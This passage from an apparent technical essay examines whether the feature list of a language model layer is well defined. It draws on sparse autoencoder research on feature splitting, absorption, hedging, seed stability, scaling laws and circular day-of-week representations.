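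The choice of decoder also matters for real models. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that are linearly represented from features that are linearly accessible, meaning that a linear readout can recover them. The paper argues that representation does not guarantee access, although the usual sparse autoencoders rely on both. Shi and colleagues report that if at most k features are present at once, a fixed linear readout that must work on every allowed input needs a width that grows almost with the square of k. The sparse search of compressed sensing needs a width that grows only with k log(n/k), where n is the number of features on the list, if the directions are suitable. A list that fits in a layer with sparse search can therefore be far too long for a linear readout.

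The choice of inputs matters in the same way. If some passages in the triangle of languages mix French and German, their activation vector is the sum of those two directions, which points exactly opposite to Spanish. The ReLU readout gives 1/2 for French, 1/2 for German and 0 for Spanish. A decoder restricted to feature values of 0 or 1 could still recover the correct answer. But a passage in all three languages has the same activation vector as a passage in none, like white and black in the colour example, so no decoder can separate them. Whether the three languages count as recoverable therefore depends on how many multilingual passages are in the test data, which the weights don't specify.

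Smith gives an example of how the description of a single feature can also depend on the inputs. He used sparse autoencoders to study how small language models from the Pythia family handle relative clauses. Several latents appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents seemed to have a narrower role when he looked at the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset. He argues that this doesn't make them narrower in the relative-clause circuit.

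### What would end the relativity

The relativity would largely disappear if one list were privileged. Leask and colleagues describe what such a list would have to be like. They call a set of units canonical if it is

- unique, meaning that there are no alternative versions of it,
- complete, meaning that it contains all the necessary features, and
- atomic, meaning that none of its units divides into smaller ones.

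Each condition rules out something from the examples above. The m neuron axes are complete because they reproduce the activations exactly, but they are not unique because any rotation of them does the same. The nine coloured shapes are not atomic if "blue square" divides into "blue" and "square". Without completeness, n would change whenever someone discovered another feature. A canonical list would fix n, and therefore the width of the superposition-free model. To check which of the features a given network represents, a researcher would still have to choose a decoder, a tolerance and a set of inputs.

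Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes and found that the smaller ones missed features, while the larger ones contained features that could be broken down further. They concluded that no single dictionary size yields a canonical list of features, and they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their result covers only one method, so a canonical list could exist that sparse autoencoders can't find.

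Some evidence points the other way. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* formalises the hypothesis that language models have an atomic set of features, and derives the prediction that sparse autoencoders of increasing size should recover a growing set of stable features. The paper reports that this holds for two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors. We should expect this result if a canonical list exists. But a set that is still growing does not yet give a value for n, and a latent could be stable across sizes without being atomic.

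Completeness may be the hardest condition to meet. Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent some or many of their features along directions, and the strong version is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong version much more speculative. According to Shi and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction and reports counterexamples to the strong version in some models. The weak version is enough for claims about particular features in superposition. But a superposition-free model of equal capability has to preserve everything the original can do, so a list of feature directions specifies it only if something close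 to the strong version is true.

Smith also doubts that a list of features would capture everything a system can do. His example is the chess program AlphaZero. If it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep came out better, the reason for the choice may not be recorded anywhere in the system. The program represents the better move only in the sense that it plays it. Smith calls this "tacit representation", a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The example shows that such systems exist, but not that language models are among them, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. But to the extent that a network's abilities are tacit, even a perfect list of its features would leave out some of its capability.

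### Meaningless or relative

One might conclude from this that "a superposition-free model of equal capability" means nothing or, more weakly, that it means something once the speaker states a list of features, a decoder class, a tolerance and a distribution of inputs.

The examples support only the weaker conclusion. A boat has one speed relative to the water and another relative to the bank, and both are well defined. Likewise, for the coloured shapes, the six-neuron layer is the superposition-free model relative to the six-item list, and a nine-neuron layer is the superposition-free model relative to the nine-item list. The strong conclusion would require showing that no list is better than any other for any purpose, which neither Smith nor Leask and colleagues claim. Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In a later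 review of his essay, Smith describes autoencoders as a tool for approximation and exploration, not for finding a model's "ground truth" variables. Both positions amount to the relative reading. In the same review, Smith calls the belief that autoencoders uncover the model's true features "SAE realism", and says that it was once extremely widespread among interpretability researchers but is now much less so.

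On the relative reading, whether a model could do without superposition depends on the list of features. Every model already does without it relative to the neuron axes, while a layer would need billions of neurons to do so relative to a list with one feature per recorded activation. The lists people care about are in between, so how much an answer matters depends on why the list was chosen. A claim that a model is free of superposition relative to a stated list also implies nothing about features that are not on it. This matters for the safety argument that Elhage and colleagues had in mind, which requires a list of everything the network represents. The relative reading may be enough for a researcher who wants to study a few thousand known features without interference, provided there is a way to measure a model against the list.

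### The reply from the network's own use

The examples so far consider one layer in isolation. In a trained network, later layers read that layer's activations in one particular way. Someone who believes the target is well defined can therefore reply that the network itself determines the list of features, namely those its later layers use.

In the language example, suppose the next layer has three neurons, one for each language, and each applies a ReLU to the inner product of the activation vector with its language's direction. On the three-language list, each neuron reads one feature. On the two-coordinate list, the German neuron computes ReLU(−a/2 + 0.87b), which is correct but less direct. Suppose instead that the next layer has one neuron that reads only a and another that reads only b. The two-coordinate list is then the simpler description. The first layer is the same in both networks,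 so which list is simpler depends on the next layer.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, relies on the same distinction. It separates features of the activations, which help to explain the statistical structure of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. It argues that methods that decompose each layer in isolation, such as sparse autoencoders, will probably find features of the activations. The post assumes that features of the model exist, as the case for a definite target requires, so although it can be read as an argument against the search for features, it supports that case while criticising the usual method.

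In the discussion under *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a commenter argued that one could notice from the activations alone, without looking at later layers, that a space splits into independent parts. The reply was that noticing the split would not tell us whether to describe the space by its parts or by their combinations, because activations can contain structure that the model doesn't use. The person who replied agreed that this was not a knockdown argument, and gave that as the reason for the "may" in the title.

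If the reply from use works, it would settle all four choices that make the target relative, not only the list of features. The decoder would be whatever the later layers compute, the tolerance would be the error those layers can absorb without changing the network's output, and the distribution would be the network's training data. This reply is the best answer to the relativity argument, but it depends on several things that nobody has yet shown for a large model.

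The list should include only features that later layers use, and being readable isn't evidence that a feature is used. Shi and colleagues report a result of Hänni and colleagues (2024) that, in suitable random, untrained one-layer networks, a linear readout can recover whether both features in any given pair of input features are present. With 1,000 input features, a list of everything readable would include all 499,500 pairs, even though an untrained network uses none of them.

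Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by activation patching, in which they replace part of a layer's activation vector with the corresponding part from a different input and see whether the output changes as expected. This is better evidence of use than showing that the feature can be read from the activations, but it can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching along a chosen subspace can have the intended effect on a model's behaviour even when a different subspace normally produces that behaviour. An experimenter would have to rule this out for each feature on the list.

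Even complete knowledge of the later weights might not be enough to choose between two lists. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the activations of the blue and square neurons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. On the six-item list, it reads two features and checks whether both are present. On the nine-item list, it reads a single feature, "blue square", along its own direction. Both descriptions are exact. Other neurons may help to decide. If one of them responds to blue things of any shape, the six-item list describes it with one feature and the nine-item list needs three. If every later neuron responds to only one combination, the nine-item list is simpler. For a network with both kinds of neuron, the better list depends on how one weighs the length of the list against the complexity of what each neuron does with it. To show that the target is definite, one would have to show that the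 same list is better under any sensible weighting.

The list would also have to be the same for all later layers and all inputs. In a language model, many later layers can read the same activations. Smith, adapting Wittgenstein, says that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, but he sees no necessary reason for that use to be the same everywhere. If one layer uses colours and another uses coloured shapes, the network's own computation gives two lists for the same activations, and the superposition-free model would have six neurons under one list and nine under the other.

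Finally, Shi and colleagues point out that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to the specified tolerance. For example, a very noisy reading can be enough for a layer whose computation depends only on whether a passage is probably French. That feature would be on the list of features in use but would fail the second clause of the definition. To rely on the network's own use, one would therefore have to replace the recoverability clause with a criterion for when a later layer uses a feature, and show that the criterion gives one answer.

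## Whether the number of features settles as dictionaries grow

If one list of features were privileged, sparse autoencoders should be able to reveal its length. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features. A dictionary of 5,000 latents would miss at least half of them, while one of 20,000 would have room for them all. Any larger dictionary should return the same 10,000 features, and the reconstruction error should stop falling. The superposition-free counterpart would then need 10,000 neurons. But if each larger dictionary returned a different list, the list's length would only reflect the dictionary size D that the researcher chose.

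### Splitting and discovery

Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that the latents a dictionary learns change with its size. A smaller dictionary had one latent that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. This is called feature splitting. The layer may have three base64 features that the smaller dictionary merged, or one that the larger dictionary split.

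Larger dictionaries also contain latents that have no counterpart in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues cite 2024 work at Anthropic in which a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. To tell new latents from those that redivide what the smaller dictionary already represents, they developed stitching, which inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if an inserted latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If the latent repeats information already there, the reconstruction counts it twice and the error usually rises.

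They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity, the inner product of two directions scaled to length 1. They counted a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. Adding these to the smallest dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent dictionary has 18% lower error than the smallest, so the new latents account for roughly half of the gain.

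One of the new latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest relatives in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's is only 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary therefore misses something about these inputs. Leask and colleagues found both new and redivided latents each time they stitched a dictionary to one twice its size, up to 12,288 latents.

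This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but it does not show how many features they miss. The similarities vary continuously, as Shi and colleagues point out, so the number of new latents depends on the chosen threshold. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 after looking at the data, and 0.4 for two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google.

### Latents made of other latents

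Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several latents in a smaller one. This is the reverse of splitting, and we would expect it if "blue" and "square" had merged into "blue square". Leask and colleagues tested for merging with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the latent directions of another dictionary instead of a network's activations. Their meta-SAE, with 2,304 latents, learned to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It used about four latents per direction and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

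The decompositions often make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein divided into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system divided into latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent dictionary.

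Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic. That is a reasonable claim about latents, but it doesn't imply that the network's features are divisible. The decomposition leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, and part of that could be specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues also note that a meta-SAE analyzes only directions, without testing activations or interventions. A network could have a separate feature for Einstein and still store it close to the directions for science and German, just as the network Prieto and colleagues trained stored "December" close to "Christmas".

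### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more harmful kind of splitting, which it calls feature absorption. A general latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should, and more specific latents activate instead. The paper uses a small construction to show why training leads to this.

Take two features whose directions, w₁ and w₂, have length 1 and are at right angles. The first is "starts with S" and the second is "is the word *short*". The second never occurs without the first. Each has the value 1 when present, so the activation vector h is 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. A dictionary has two latents, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the first feature the second latent absorbs:

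- Latent 1 has the value ReLU(h · (w₁ − δw₂)) and the direction w₁.
- Latent 2 has the value ReLU(h · w₂) and the direction w₂ + δw₁.

| h | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| w₁ + w₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the solutions differ only in their sparsity penalty. If the first feature occurs alone with probability q and both occur with probability r, the expected sum of the latent values is

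q + r(2 − δ).

This falls steadily from q + 2r to q + r as δ rises. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent does not fire on *short*, and the *short* latent alone supplies both directions.

The construction lets the direction of latent 2 grow longer than 1, which many autoencoders forbid. The effect remains if its length is fixed at 1. Latent 2 then needs the value √(1 + δ²) to compensate, and the sum for an input with both features, 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. More importantly, as Shi and colleagues point out, the argument compares solutions within one family and does not prove that the best possible solution involves absorption.

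Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders with four latents on artificial data containing four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, each latent matched one feature. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent was inactive whenever both were present, and the rarer feature's latent combined the two directions. The other two latents were unaffected. A weaker form of absorption appeared when the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time. Absorption also appeared in an autoencoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their values.

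One test for absorption in a language model used a property with known answers, the first letter of a token. A dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a latent that activates on tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which would be 1 with no misses and no false alarms, is 0.81. It does not activate on the token "short", but a latent for variants of that word does.

To check whether this second latent supplies the missing information, they compared it with a linear probe, a classifier trained on the activations with the correct letters as labels. The similarity between the "short" latent's direction and the probe's direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero lowered the model's raw score for S, relative to the average of the other letters,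 by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is strong causal evidence that the "short" latent supplies the missing information, but the test covers only one latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Among the tokens that the probe classifies correctly, they counted those on which none of the letter's own latents are active and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than any other. The average rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and Shi and colleagues reported that its highest values were about 0.35.

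These rates are rough. Chanin and colleagues think they are probably underestimates, because the measure leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. But the measure also depends on three hand-set thresholds, and Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of its false positives. It covers only spelling and stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then moved the letter information to a different token.

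### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary avoids some splitting but can merge correlated features into a single latent. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study, also with Chanin as first author, of this effect, which is called hedging. When a dictionary has fewer latents than the layer has features, merging them can lower its reconstruction error if they are correlated. Hedging gets stronger as the dictionary gets narrower. Because it comes from the reconstruction term, it occurs even without a sparsity penalty.

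The two features from the absorption example illustrate this. Suppose "starts with S" occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with *short* on 5%, and the dictionary has one latent and no fixed offset. A latent with direction w₁ misses w₂ on 5% of inputs, so its expected squared error is 0.05. Tilting the direction about 13 degrees towards w₂ is optimal and lowers the error to about 0.038, so the "starts with S" latent includes some of *short*. With two latents and a sparsity penalty, the *short* latent includes some of "starts with S". Neither dictionary recovers the two original features, although the second has the right number of latents.

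Shi and colleagues argue that a dictionary that merges two correlated features may describe the network correctly if the network itself stores them along nearly the same direction. They also report a 2026 study by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which found that having too few latents active at once led to mixtures of correlated features, and having too many led to a different kind of mixture. The study concluded that many commonly used dictionaries have too few. Dictionary size and sparsity, both chosen by the researcher, therefore affect which features appear on the list.

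### Training the same dictionary again

Even with both settings fixed, the list could depend on the random seed used to start training. Leask and colleagues compared pairs of dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other, again with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this by training 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, 64 of which were active at a time. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar one. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

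The lower average doesn't show that wider dictionaries are less stable, because the two studies also used different layers and kinds of autoencoder. The division of latents into two groups is more informative. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it does so in at most 5%. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings more often (38.9% against 11.3%), and those of stable latents mentioned phrases more often (32.0% against 4.1%).

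The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, because the unstable ones were less active. Even so, removing the unstable latents had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the language model's next-token predictions. They then built new dictionaries from the most reproducible latents of many runs, and after some further training these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries. This supports the idea that a fairly stable core of latents exists, at least for one layer, one dictionary size and one level of sparsity.

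The unstable latents point in different directions from run to run, but together they lie mostly in the same region of activation space, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to mean that each run picks different axes for the same subspace. In artificial data, they confirmed that an autoencoder can recover the subspace spanned by known features without recovering the individual features. The two-neuron language example had the same ambiguity, since any rotation of its two coordinates worked equally well. For this part of the layer, training determines roughly which subspace a superposition-free model has to reproduce, but not what each neuron should stand for. Even the subspace is a fairly loose constraint, because the unstable latents take up 59–65% of the layer's dimensions by the paper's measure of effective dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

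Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a latent is correct. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so 96 runs could all produce a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short". Agreement can even come from the set-up. Shi and colleagues report that in a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung, runs of an autoencoder design known for its stability agreed because they all started from the same initial dictionary. The stability advantage disappeared when each run had its own.

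### An error that does not go to zero

The reconstruction error should also level off once a dictionary has a latent for every feature. In the eight dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, it fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the size rose from 768 to 98,304. Each doubling reduced the error by less than the one before, and the last reduced it by 6%. The number of active latents stayed close to 43 across the six largest dictionaries, so an increase in active latents doesn't explain the improvement.

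Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that the error follows smooth scaling laws as dictionaries grow. According to Shi and colleagues, the fit needs two parts, a power of D that shrinks as D grows and a constant that does not. A 2025 fit by Engels and colleagues for a layer of Gemma 2 9B has the same form:

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317).

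This formula gives about 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million. As the dictionary grows, the percentage falls toward 18.6%, and halving the remaining gap takes about nine times as many latents. The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that Engels and colleagues measured, and it does not prove that no method could do better.

Neither the shrinking term nor the constant singles out a dictionary size n. If the layer had a finite number of sparse features and the dictionaries had grown large enough to include them all, the curve should stop falling at that size. A smooth curve means either that the layer has more sparse features than the largest dictionary tested can hold or that it has no finite number of them.

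The constant could mean that part of the activation vector is not made of sparse features. Gao and colleagues proposed such an unstructured component, and Shi and colleagues describe the evidence for it. When the autoencoders had to reconstruct random noise of the same dimension, the error scaled as about D^−0.04, compared with D^−0.26 for GPT-2 activations. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by about 3% on noise and by 16% on the part of the GPT-2 error that can shrink. A noise-like component in the activations would leave an error that hardly shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it would look like a constant in a fit.

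Engels and colleagues model the leftover error as a mixture of features not yet learned, a dense component and errors that the autoencoder itself introduces. Features that lie along curves may also add to the error. If much of the error is dense, a list of sparse features would never be complete, and a superposition-free model built from the list would lack whatever the network does with the dense part.

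### Network or instrument

All of this could mean that the network has no fixed list of features, or it could result from faults in sparse autoencoders. To tell these apart, one can apply an autoencoder to data whose features are known. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) does this with data that has only two features. Each data point is either μ or −μ, chosen by a coin flip, plus independent noise with variance 1 in each dimension, where μ is a fixed vector in 100 dimensions. The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing towards μ and the other towards −μ.

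That dictionary leaves the noise in the other 99 dimensions unexplained, which adds 99 to its expected squared error. A dictionary with 1,000 latents can reconstruct some of the noise. Shi and colleagues report that a randomly constructed dictionary of that size had a lower total loss (error plus sparsity penalty) than the best two-latent dictionary at every penalty weight tested up to about 7. The result does not depend on a limited sample, so more data would not recover the two-latent solution.

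The noise has no features of its own, so any set of latents the larger dictionary uses to cover it is arbitrary, even though the noise is a real part of the data. If real activations also contain a dense component, as the constant in the scaling laws suggests, some of the splitting in real dictionaries could have the same cause. The paper also found splitting in GPT-2 when the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A property of the sentence with only two possible values was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those ten latents play different roles in the network.

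The absorption experiment is an even clearer case because it involves no superposition. Its four features are at right angles in 50 dimensions, so the layer is already its own superposition-free counterpart and n is exactly four. The autoencoder had the right number of latents, yet two of them came out wrong. Dictionaries can therefore fail even when the list of features is known and short, so their failure to converge does not prove that no definite list exists.

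Absorption may also explain part of the meta-SAE result. Once the *short* latent has absorbed "starts with S", its direction is a sum of two parts, and a meta-SAE could separate them even if the network's own features were atomic. "Words starting with a capital E", one of the parts of the Einstein latent, seems to have been absorbed in the same way. If so, some of the evidence against atomic latents reflects how autoencoders combine features, not whether the network's own features are atomic.

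But the same experiments rule out the main method for finding the list, because in both artificial cases a wrong dictionary has a lower training loss than the right one. Better optimisation or more data would therefore not help, and might make the result worse. Someone who believes the target is well defined can still say that a list exists, but can't determine n by training ever larger dictionaries of the usual kind.

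The test on "short" suggests a better, though limited, method. Removing the probe's direction eliminated the effect of the "short" latent on the model's answer, which suggests that the network uses a common "starts with S" direction even though the dictionary divides it between latents. The reply that appeals to the network's own use needs this kind of evidence. But Chanin and colleagues could get it only because they already knew the feature and had labels for it. The method can check a proposed feature, but it cannot produce the complete list.

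### Building in a hierarchy

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders in 2025 to try to fix the training objective. The researcher chooses several dictionary sizes, and for each size n, the first n latents must reconstruct the activation vector on their own. The training objective sums the errors across all sizes. Early latents then tend to represent broad features, and later ones can add detail without taking over what the earlier ones represent.

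The two-feature example shows why this reduces absorption. Suppose the first nested dictionary contains only latent 1 and the second contains both latents. If latent 1 has the value 1 − δ when both features are present, the first dictionary's squared error on that input is 1 + δ². Absorption adds rδ² to the expected error and reduces the sparsity penalty by λrδ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The best value of δ is λ/2, which is close to zero for a small λ, whereas it was 1 with an ordinary autoencoder.

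However, the example keeps the direction of latent 1 fixed. The first nested dictionary is narrow, so its error also falls if that direction tilts towards the second feature, as in hedging. Nesting therefore removes one incentive to distort the features but not this one.

In practice, Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries on two language models. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to about 65,000 latents, absorption worsened for every design except Matryoshka. At the larger size, a Matryoshka design also ranked first on five of the eight measures, although its reconstruction at a given sparsity was only middling.

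To train a Matryoshka dictionary, the researcher assumes that broad features come before specific ones and decides in advance how many belong at each level. Shi and colleagues note that this does not establish that the network uses such a hierarchy. In the example of coloured shapes, neither "blue" nor "square" is more general than the other, and "blue square" falls under both. The dictionary also returns several lists of features, one for each nested size, and the training does not determine which of them has length n.

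Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Matryoshka latents still vary between runs and between levels of sparsity. To look for a core that lasts, they started from a published dictionary of about 65,000 latents on a layer of Gemma 2 2B. They estimated how much each early latent contributes to the model's next-token loss and kept the smallest set responsible for 90% of the total. They then froze the weights that determine what those latents respond to, reset everything else and trained again. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been in the core for both of the last two.

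As a check, they also froze the same number of random directions, and training pushed those latents towards inactivity, so the 197 are useful to the autoencoder. But each round inherited its core from the one before, so a latent that lasted had only remained useful, which is weaker evidence than several independent runs finding it. Lasting cores also depended on the sparsity setting. In shorter trials, Martin-Linares and Ling saw substantial carry-over between rounds only with targets of 160 or 320 active latents, and training collapsed with a target of 640. Their procedure considers only the existing core and the first nested dictionary, so it doesn't show how many narrower features the layer has.

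## Features with several dimensions or continuous values

Feature lists may also fail to converge because some features don't lie along a single direction. A superposition-free model has one neuron per feature, which assumes that one number can record a feature's value. One number can record whether a passage is in French, but it can't record the day of the week if neighbouring days are to have similar values, because Sunday is next to Monday but also at the other end of the week. The days fit on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Quantities such as temperature vary continuously, so the number of neurons depends on how finely one divides the scale.

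### Seven days in a plane

Suppose a layer with two neurons records which day of the week a passage mentions, and no passage mentions more than one. The layer stores the days in calendar order at the corners of a regular heptagon. Each corner is at distance 1 from the origin, and neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart.

One list of features for this layer has seven entries, "Monday" to "Sunday", each with the value 1 or 0. The directions of neighbouring days have an inner product of 0.62, and those of days further apart have −0.22 or −0.90, so every feature overlaps with every other. A ReLU decoder still recovers all seven exactly by taking the inner product of the activation vector with each day's direction, subtracting 0.62, dividing by 0.38 and applying the ReLU. This gives 1 for the right day and 0 for the rest. The layer meets both clauses of the definition, so it has seven features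 in superposition, and its superposition-free counterpart has seven neurons.

Another list has a single feature, "day of the week", whose value is a point in the plane. No other feature overlaps with it, so the two-neuron layer has no superposition and is its own superposition-free counterpart. "One neuron per feature" makes no sense here because representing this feature takes both neurons.

The activations are identical under both lists, so they don't determine whether the counterpart has seven neurons or two. The triangle of languages had a similar ambiguity, but its two coordinates were arbitrary. Here the plane itself is meaningful, because nearby points represent nearby days.

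The seven-item list again depends on the choice of decoder. If a passage mentions Monday only faintly, so that the activation vector has length 0.5, the ReLU decoder outputs no day, because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.62. The list then needs a decoder that compares the seven inner products and picks the largest.

### When a plane counts as one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether a group of dimensions holds one feature or several. They define a feature with k dimensions as a function that assigns a list of k numbers to some of the inputs, and they call the feature active on those inputs. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its k dimensions divides them into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

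- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent.
- **A mixture:** the inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

Latitude and longitude are an example of the separable case, and dog breed, with one dimension per breed, is an example of the mixture. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift turns it into either case.

Real data rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the minimum, over all rotations, of the mutual information between a and b, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that fall within a narrow band around some line, or the equivalent in more dimensions. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest an irreducible feature.

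The heptagon scores reasonably well. However the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, so the two are far from independent. A narrow band can hold at most two of the seven corners, so the mixture index is about 29% if the days are equally common. If each day had its own neuron, the "Monday" neuron would be zero on six days out of seven, and the index would be at least 86%. These scores support treating the plane as one feature, but they measure a degree, so someone has to choose a cutoff.

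To search real models, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. They then reconstructed the activations from each group's latents alone and plotted the result in two dimensions. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the combined scores. They also found circles for days and months in the open model Mistral 7B.

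The search found few other interpretable multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that their grouping method is weak, that some features have more than two dimensions, and that such features are in fact rare. They also acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical. An irreducible point cloud need not be a unit that the network uses.

### Patching the circle

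Two kinds of question test whether models use the circles. One asks which day comes a certain number of days after a given day, as in "Two days from Monday is", and the other does the same for months. The table shows how many answers each model got right and the score expected from guessing at random among the days or months.

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
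| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles but cannot do either task, so a circle alone is not evidence that a model uses it to calculate. Engels and colleagues ran their causal tests on the other two models.

They took a layer's activations at the word for the starting day and trained a probe to find a plane in which the seven days lie on a circle. Then they moved the activation to a different day's position on that circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. If the plane represents the day, the model should answer as if the question had named the other day. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer with its activations from the other question, especially for days of the week. It usually worked better than replacing the five dimensions where the activations varied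 most. The effect faded from about layer 15 of Mistral 7B, where the model copies the day to a later word.

The sparse autoencoder's circle worked nearly as well as the trained probe's, and it carried over better to nearby layers. In Mistral 7B, the autoencoder's plane from layer 8 still had a useful effect on layer 6, but a probe trained on layer 8 did not.

This is strong evidence that these models represent the day of the week in a two-dimensional plane, but it doesn't show which of the two lists is correct, because seven superposed day features would lie in the same plane. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. They found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle, and took this as a sign that the model uses the circle as a multidimensional representation. But the answer would also depend on the angle if the next layer had seven detectors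 and acted on whichever responded most strongly, because that would always be the detector closest in angle, whatever the length of the vector.

Continuity is another possible test. In an informal note on multidimensional features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests that if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this is some evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues tried phrases such as "very late on Monday" in Mistral 7B, and the activations moved around the circle towards the next day.

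Superposed features could produce the same shift. If the phrase activated "Monday" at 1 and "Tuesday" at 0.3, their sum in the heptagon would lie about 11 degrees from Monday toward Tuesday. Continuity therefore makes the two-dimensional description more natural but does not rule out the list of seven features.

### Correlated words can form a circle too

Circles can also arise from one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU network of *Toy Models of Superposition* on twelve features whose correlations ran in a cycle, with each feature occurring most often with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the twelve directions in a circle. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions. With twelve, all the directions were at right angles to one another, and the circle disappeared.

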